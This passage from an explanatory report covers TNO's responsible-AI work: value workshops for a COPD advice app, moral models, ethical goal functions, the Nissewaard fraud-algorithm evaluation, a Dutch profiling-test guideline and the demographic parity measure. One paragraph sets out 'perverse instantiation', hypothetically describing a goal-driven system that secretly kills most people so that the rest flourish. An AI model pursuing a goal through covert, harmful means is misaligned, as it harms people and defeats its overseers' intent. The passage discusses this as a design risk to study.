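In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks who has the right to choose the principles for AI in a society whose members disagree about values, and how to prevent some people from imposing their views on others. Here the answer should depend on who is affected. Clinicians and patients are well placed to judge which symptoms need a doctor. But when appointments are scarce, each extra referral makes someone else wait, and that person took no part in the workshop. Insurers were also absent, and the researchers point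 out that their priorities may conflict with those of patients. A decision to ignore scarcity should therefore be made by a body that answers to the public for the distribution of care, with the workshop able to advise it.

TNO is involved in at least one attempt to consult more widely. Waag's *Participatieve methoden voor alignment van taalmodellen* describes a project, begun in January 2026, in which the research organisation works with TNO and civil society groups to test a participatory method for identifying values and embedding them in the language model GPT-NL.

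### How much the workshops establish

The two workshops had three participants each. The first group were TNO employees, and the researchers recruited the second through their own networks, so the results are weak evidence of what COPD patients or Dutch health professionals want. Ziegfeld and colleagues present the values and scales as illustrations and the method as their contribution. The evidence for the method is encouraging, because people with different backgrounds reached explicit decisions on a subject where discussion easily stays vague. It is unknown whether another group would reach similar decisions.

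The researchers did not build the results into Aerial or test whether patients fared better. They also say that they have no settled way to turn a qualitative discussion into numbers for a mathematical model or to reconcile stakeholders who want different things, and that the effects of advice are hard to predict. For example, a patient may feel more independent at first when the app recommends home care but feel abandoned after a few weeks, a change that a formula based only on current levels would miss.

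### Implementing and monitoring a moral model

There is less information about the last two steps. Van den Broek and Passmann report that in 2025 MMAIS produced tools for specifying desired behaviour, "uncertainty-aware moral decision-support technologies", and a monitoring framework to prevent unacceptable behaviour such as inappropriate profiling. They give no test results for any of these.

Uncertainty about a patient's symptoms affects what the app should recommend. Suppose the app puts a 70% chance on shortness of breath at level 3 and a 30% chance on level 4. If it uses the most likely level, it recommends medication, despite a substantial chance that the patient needs a professional. If it always assumes the worst plausible level, it refers far too many people. A better system might ask another question or take a second measurement first. This example is hypothetical, and TNO's technology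 may handle the problem differently.

Monitoring would start once the app is in use. It could compare the advice given to smokers and non-smokers with the same symptoms, and alert the operator to any difference that nobody had approved. TNO also addresses profiling in other work, having co-developed the Dutch guideline presented in *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026).

In November 2026, the trade publication Engineers Online reported in *TNO ontwikkelt meetinstrument om verantwoord gedrag van AI te controleren* that TNO is developing a measuring instrument for responsible AI behaviour, meant to show how far AI systems keep to predetermined values in practice. Four days earlier, TNO had published a piece on methods to identify values, translate them into design choices, implement them and monitor them during use. These are the steps of MMAIS, so the instrument very probably comes from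 that flagship or builds on it.

Such an instrument would fill a gap, because a promise to respect privacy or safety is worth little if nobody can check it. But it measures agreement with values that people have already specified, so someone still has to ask whether the specification was right. If the COPD app followed the maximum rule perfectly, it would get a perfect score even if it overwhelmed medical practices with patients who had a mild cough.

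### Earlier work on ethical goal functions

Several years earlier, Leon Kester of TNO and Nadisha-Marie Aliman of Utrecht University had taken a theoretical approach to the problem. They wanted society to write "ethical goal functions", formulas that score how ethically desirable a course of events is. An AI system would then choose the action with the highest expected score. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) describes these functions as a tool for meaningful control of autonomous systems.

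Aliman and Kester address the danger of "perverse instantiation", in which a system achieves a goal as worded but in a way that nobody intended. A system told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a grin. More careful wording does not remove the danger. A system that had to make all people flourish could secretly kill most of them until the remaining few were flourishing. Aliman and Kester blame functions that score only the final state, not how people today would feel about the way it is reached.

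*Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019) proposes replacing the usual utility function U(s′), which scores the outcome s′, with Uₓ(s, a, s′). The new function scores the whole transition from a starting situation s through an action a to the outcome, as judged by a particular person x. For example, two COPD patients might both recover at home within a week, but one chose home care while the other asked for a doctor and the app refused. U(s′) is the same for both if it covers only their health, whereas Uₓ(s, a, s′) can take the refusal into account.

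Aliman and Kester concede that people cannot score every possible transition, so any function used in practice will be an approximation. They suggest updating it at regular intervals, much as democracies hold elections.

Like this approach, MMAIS involves explicit values, a role for society in setting them, regular revision and the aim of meaningful control. The two also share some history. Aliman and Kester trace the term "ethical goal function" partly to a 2018 paper by Werkhoven and colleagues. *Moral programming*, a later chapter based on their framework, calls for updatable models of morality that an AI system can read, which is close to MMAIS's stated goal.

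Even so, there is no clear evidence that MMAIS builds on their framework. Ziegfeld and colleagues cite neither of them. They start from Value Sensitive Design, a tradition in design research that considers the values of users and other affected people early in a technology's development, and from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's method of breaking values down into design requirements. The mathematics also differs, because an ethical goal function needs numbers for how much better one outcome is than another, while the maximum rule only needs the three kinds of advice to be put in order. A group can agree on an order far more easily in an afternoon.

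### Can a formula capture a value?

The main objection to moral models is that values are hard to capture in a formula. Their meaning depends on the setting; for example, autonomy can mean free speech for a journalist and a say in treatment for a patient. Values also conflict, and people who share them disagree about which should take priority. Any formula also leaves something out. Aliman and Kester make this point with a law from cybernetics, the study of control systems, which holds that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it has to handle. A formula that omits something people care about will give wrong results in cases that depend on it, and an attacker can search for those cases.

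TNO replies that its models can be revised and that MMAIS develops each one for a specific context. It accepts that values differ between cultures and change over time. This is a good answer for the COPD app, because the app gives only three kinds of advice and a professional can take over when the formula does not fit. The makers can also change the scales quickly if they prove wrong. Leaving out the moral model would not avoid the problem, because the app would still have a threshold for calling the doctor, probably one that a developer had picked without consulting anyone.

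The reply is less convincing for the self-driving car. TNO writes that a moral model would let a car calculate the morally just behaviour "in every imaginable situation", which is hard to reconcile with a modest local model. A car encounters far more kinds of situation than a COPD app, often with no time to hand over to a person, and revising the model afterwards doesn't help anyone already hurt. The model can also be revised only if somebody notices the mistake and has the authority to correct it. A patient whom the app wrongly keeps at home may never find out that they would have been sent to a doctor under a different threshold.

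## What happens when public bodies and employers use this research?

Public bodies mostly encounter Appl.AI's research through the AI Oversight Lab, which TNO set up to help them decide whether and how to use algorithms. The Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC) co-financed the Lab as one of its use cases. It considered the existing guidelines for trustworthy AI too abstract for municipalities and inspectorates, so the Lab was to examine real systems and turn the lessons into criteria and tools.

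The subject was sensitive at the time. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal, in which thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* recounts.

### The Nissewaard algorithm

The Lab's best-documented case is the municipality of Nissewaard, which used an algorithm to choose welfare recipients for fraud checks. Marjolein Hoff, the municipality's data protection officer, explained the system in August 2020 in its *De FG over gebruik algoritmen*. Until about 2018, inspectors reviewed the files of all roughly 2,300 recipients every year, spending three hours on each. The municipality then hired Totta Data Lab to give each recipient a risk score. After that, inspectors examined only the ten highest-scoring files each quarter, or 40 a year.

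Totta's program used 500 decision trees, each testing a different combination of data for patterns associated with past fraud. Hoff gives the example of someone under 51 who first received benefits after age 29, had missed several appointments without giving a reason, and had more than three signals of vehicle ownership. This person might be trading cars without declaring the income. Younger people and people with more children also scored higher. Hoff says their circumstances change more often, so they have more to report and more chances to forget.

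Hoff concluded that Nissewaard met the requirements for using algorithms. The municipality had also asked the Utrecht Data School for an ethical review. Nissewaard was the first of more than 30 organisations reviewed to receive no recommendations for changes.

TNO, by contrast, found that it was hard to check whether Totta met the requirements for using the algorithm, including those on transparency, and that the program gave different outcomes for the same input. State Secretary Wiersma summarised these findings for parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Kent (SP)* (2021). TNO's *AI Oversight Lab* describes how researchers interviewed municipal staff and the developer, then assessed whether the model was verifiable, behaved as intended and suited the way the organisation worked. Nissewaard stopped using the program.

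The second finding is more damaging. A likely cause is that programs of this type usually build their trees partly at random, so rebuilding them from the same data can change the scores. With 2,300 people and ten places per quarter, a small change can decide who is investigated. Someone ranked eighth in one run could be ranked fourteenth in the next and not be investigated.

A simple rerun might have exposed this, so the two earlier reviews presumably did not include one. They dealt with privacy and ethics, and a system can pass such a review even if it does not work. Hoff relied heavily on the fact that Totta received no data on nationality, ethnicity, religion or health.

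The municipality stopped using the algorithm because it was unreliable and hard to check. Neither TNO's summary nor Wiersma's answer states whether it discriminated.

The evaluation had little formal effect elsewhere. Wiersma did not know whether other municipalities used Totta's services and had no power to stop them. He supported data-driven enforcement in general and offered to tell municipalities about TNO's findings.

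The Lab also worked for the Immigration and Naturalisation Service (IND), which had a model for spotting violations by recognised sponsors, the employers and other organisations that bring people to the Netherlands. TNO analysed how the model handled sensitive variables such as nationality, and its findings went into a report to parliament. According to TNO, the IND acted on the recommendations and worked with the Lab on a follow-up study. In its account, TNO does not give the size of any bias it found.

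### A guideline for testing profiling algorithms

Nissewaard had used the algorithm for years before it learned of the problem. NTA 8047, a guideline that the Dutch standards body NEN published in mid-2026, is meant to help organisations find such faults earlier. It describes how to test profiling algorithms for indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral criterion disadvantages a particular group. An NTA, or Dutch Technical Agreement, is a voluntary agreement on a subject that has no formal standard yet.

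Cor Veenman, a senior scientist at TNO, gives the example of an algorithm that flags people who often pay in cash as possible money launderers. Cash is more common in some cultures, so the algorithm singles out their members even without data on origin. Hoff's argument about Nissewaard has the same weakness, because leaving out nationality does not help much if the number of children or the pattern of missed appointments differs between groups.

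TNO reports that 35 organisations, including the Tax Administration, universities and civil society groups, worked on the guideline for more than a year. Organisations use the 65-page document roughly as a checklist, covering what their algorithm is for, which data and assumptions it relies on, how they will test it before and during use, and how they will explain and answer for the results.

Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026) explains that the NTA is for systems that do not count as AI under the EU's AI Act, such as fixed rules for selecting files. Nissewaard's model, which drew on earlier fraud cases, would probably count as AI. A handwritten list of rules probably would not, even if it picked the same people and they noticed no difference. Veenman therefore calls the guideline a "safety net".

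The guideline has no results yet. The Ministry of the Interior wants to run pilots to see how it works in practice and which government organisations need to start using it.

### What demographic parity can and cannot show

According to Veenman, one of the guideline's minimum requirements is demographic parity, which means that an algorithm selects people from different groups at the same rate. A significant deviation is a warning, and the organisation must justify it or revise its approach.

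In a hypothetical municipality, 1,000 of the 10,000 residents have a migration background, and an algorithm selects 200 people for a check. Under parity, 20 of those selected would have a migration background, because this group makes up 10% of residents. If 60 do, the selection rate is 60/1,000 = 6% for this group and 140/9,000 ≈ 1.6% for everyone else, which makes a resident with a migration background almost four times as likely to be checked as other residents.

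Chance is not a plausible explanation, because a random draw of 200 residents would usually include between 12 and 28 people from the group. But the test is weak when the selection is small. If inspectors drew ten files at random each quarter, three or more would come from a group of this relative size about once every fourteen quarters. A municipality that checks as few people as Nissewaard did would therefore need years of data.

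The result also depends on the comparison group. Suppose the algorithm only selects from the municipality's 1,000 welfare recipients, 300 of whom have a migration background. The same selection of 60 people with a migration background and 140 without then includes 20% of each group, which satisfies parity. The municipality would still have to ask why it checks welfare recipients and not, say, business owners who receive subsidies.

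Parity also provides no information about errors. The table shows two invented outcomes for the original 10,000 residents.

| Outcome | Group | Selected | Violations found | Checks that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Migration background | 20 (2%) | 4 | 80% |
| | Others | 180 (2%) | 90 | 50% |
| Unequal selection rates | Migration background | 60 (6%) | 30 | 50% |
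| | Others | 140 (1.6%) | 70 | 50% |

In the first outcome, the algorithm passes the parity test but is much worse at choosing whom to check in the smaller group. In the second, it fails the test, but its checks find rule-breakers at the same rate in both groups. That equal rate does not prove the algorithm is fair, because the table leaves out people who broke the rules but were never checked.

A parity figure also doesn't show whether a difference is illegal, because the law allows some differences that have an objective justification. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), from Eindhoven University of Technology, examines how far fairness measures overlap with the legal test.

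### Should governments profile people at all?

In June 2026, the month TNO presented the guideline, the human rights organisation Amnesty International argued that testing cannot solve the problem. Its *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on predictive, profiling and risk assessment systems in law enforcement, migration and social security. The ban would cover both rule-based systems and those that learn from data, even if a human makes the final decision. Amnesty also wants states to prohibit the development and sale of such systems, and authorities to stop using them now, without waiting for new laws.

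Amnesty surveyed 133 peer-reviewed publications for its argument, which starts with problems in the data. Nobody can observe a person's "risk of fraud", so developers use substitutes such as past errors in benefit claims, many of which were honest mistakes. The records also reflect whom the authorities chose to check in the past. If a model flags one group more often, inspectors check that group more and find more violations, which become evidence for checking it again. Amnesty considers fairness measures inadequate because they adjust the statistics without removing these causes. It adds that technical safeguards can hinder a ban.

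Instead, Amnesty recommends simpler procedures, help desks and plain-language guidance, so that fewer people make mistakes. It says authorities should investigate someone for fraud only if they have concrete evidence about that person. It also mentions well-designed random sampling as an alternative.

Veenman notes that governments already use these algorithms and that many of them fall outside the AI Act. Without the guideline, their developers would have little to guide them. He also wants the algorithms to be effective, since one with "zero bias that delivers no results also fails its purpose". He does not promise that following the guideline will eliminate discrimination, and says the organisation using the system remains responsible.

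Both sides hold that removing sensitive variables is not enough to prevent discrimination and that simple rules can discriminate too. They disagree about whether an authority may profile people in these fields if it tests the system and can justify the differences. In one of TNO's examples, a municipality uses an algorithm to determine who is eligible for a provision. If the provision is a form of social security and the algorithm profiles applicants, Amnesty's ban would cover this use.

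They also differ on what a check does to the person selected. Wiersma told parliament in 2021 that profiling spares many people a request for information, and that those selected are in principle no worse off than people in a random sample. Amnesty objects that selection by profile already treats someone as a suspect because they resemble others. Selection by profile does differ from random selection in this way, even if the inspector asks the same questions, particularly for someone the same profile selects year after year.

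Amsterdam followed emerging best practices and spent heavily on Smart Check, a system for screening welfare applications, according to a joint investigation presented by the Pulitzer Center. In a pilot with live applications, the city found that the system was still not fair and effective.

Together with Nissewaard, this supports Amnesty's position on welfare fraud, at least until an authority can show that its system is fair and clearly better than random checks. But two failures do not prove that every such system must fail, and Amnesty would not accept better detection rates as a justification anyway. As long as there is no ban, the guideline gives authorities a way to find out whether a system should be withdrawn. Its value depends on whether they act on a bad result, as Nissewaard did.

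### Tools that assist a decision

TNO also builds tools for people who make decisions about others. ObjectivEye, which TNO presents as "AI-assisted human recruitment", is for employers. The Mulder Miner is for government officials who handle objections to traffic fines. Its name presumably refers to the Mulder Act, under which the Dutch state deals with minor traffic offences outside criminal law. Both tools are meant to assist the recruiter or official, who makes the decision.

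Organisations have to measure whether this division of work improves decisions. For example, software might suggest the right outcome for 90 out of 100 objections. If officials approve every suggestion, ten people get a wrong decision, the same number as with the software alone. If officials instead catch six of the ten errors but wrongly overrule eight correct suggestions, 88 decisions are right, two fewer than with the software alone. A useful pilot would therefore compare officials without the tool, the software by itself and the two together. It should also include cases in which the software is known to be wrong, as TNO's insulin experiments did.

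In recruitment, it is harder to establish the right answer because an employer can find out how the people it hired performed, but not how rejected applicants would have performed. A tool that learns from past hiring decisions may reproduce the preferences of earlier recruiters.

### Generative AI at work

GRAIL, the flagship on responsible generative AI, also includes measures of decision quality, along with aids to critical thinking and tests for bias in Dutch. The bias tests matter because a model that does well in English may behave differently in another language. A tester could ask a model for a reference letter for a nurse, once with a typically Dutch name and once with a Moroccan one, and compare the praise. A test translated from English would miss the difference between Dutch words such as *verpleegkundige*, a neutral word for a nurse, and *verpleegster*, which means a female nurse.

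In January 2026, TNO announced that it was working with major organisations on a "critical thinking toolbox" for employees who use generative AI. The toolbox closely fits GRAIL's aims. The need for it is growing, as TNO reports that public organisations had eight times as many generative AI applications in 2025 as in 2024. TNO also notes that many public AI projects never get beyond the pilot phase.

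The State Supervision of Mines, one of the organisations in the pilot phase, is exploring generative AI to help inspectors with desk research. The AI Oversight Lab worked with it on an evaluation method based on seven principles of responsible AI, and they tested an application technically and with users. The Lab also examined whether the inspectorate had the skills and procedures to use AI beyond a pilot. TNO reports that the inspectorate learned how to include the seven principles in development, but does not report whether inspectors found better information or worked faster.

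TNO is building GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, with SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. They want to give the Netherlands a model that does not depend on foreign technology companies and whose training data its makers can account for. The Ministry of Economic Affairs funded it with 13.5 million euros. The partners were still working on the model in 2026, when TNO and Waag began their project on its values. GPT-NL is not one of Appl.AI's flagships, but it is an obvious candidate for GRAIL's Dutch bias tests.

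### TNO's several roles

TNO develops AI systems, advises public bodies on their use and evaluates algorithms. It also helped write the guideline for testing algorithms, and offers to help organisations apply it by working through the checklist or testing for bias. ICAI's *AI4Oversight Lab* describes a research partnership between TNO, two universities and four national inspectorates.

Combining these roles has advantages. Researchers who have analysed a real fraud algorithm know what a guideline should cover, and few organisations have people who understand the technology, the law and the daily work of an inspector. The Nissewaard case also shows that TNO is willing to give a client unwelcome findings.

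The combination still creates a risk, because an evaluator that hopes for follow-up work has a reason to recommend improvements when it might otherwise have recommended stopping. At the IND, the Lab's evaluation led to further research with the Lab. A co-author of a guideline also benefits if organisations need help using it. These risks are inferences from TNO's position, and nothing in the Nissewaard or IND case shows that TNO softened a verdict.

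Some safeguards exist. TNO was one of 35 organisations behind the NTA, which public bodies can use free of charge and without TNO's help. The Nissewaard and IND findings both reached parliament, where outsiders could question them. A further safeguard would be for TNO never to be the sole evaluator of a system it helped to design. Amnesty wants profiling banned in some fields, and in others it recommends independent impact assessments that involve human rights experts and people from the affected communities. Those communities are the group most clearly missing from TNO's accounts of its evaluations. At Nissewaard, the researchers interviewed the municipality's staff and the developer, but TNO does not mention interviews with anyone on welfare.
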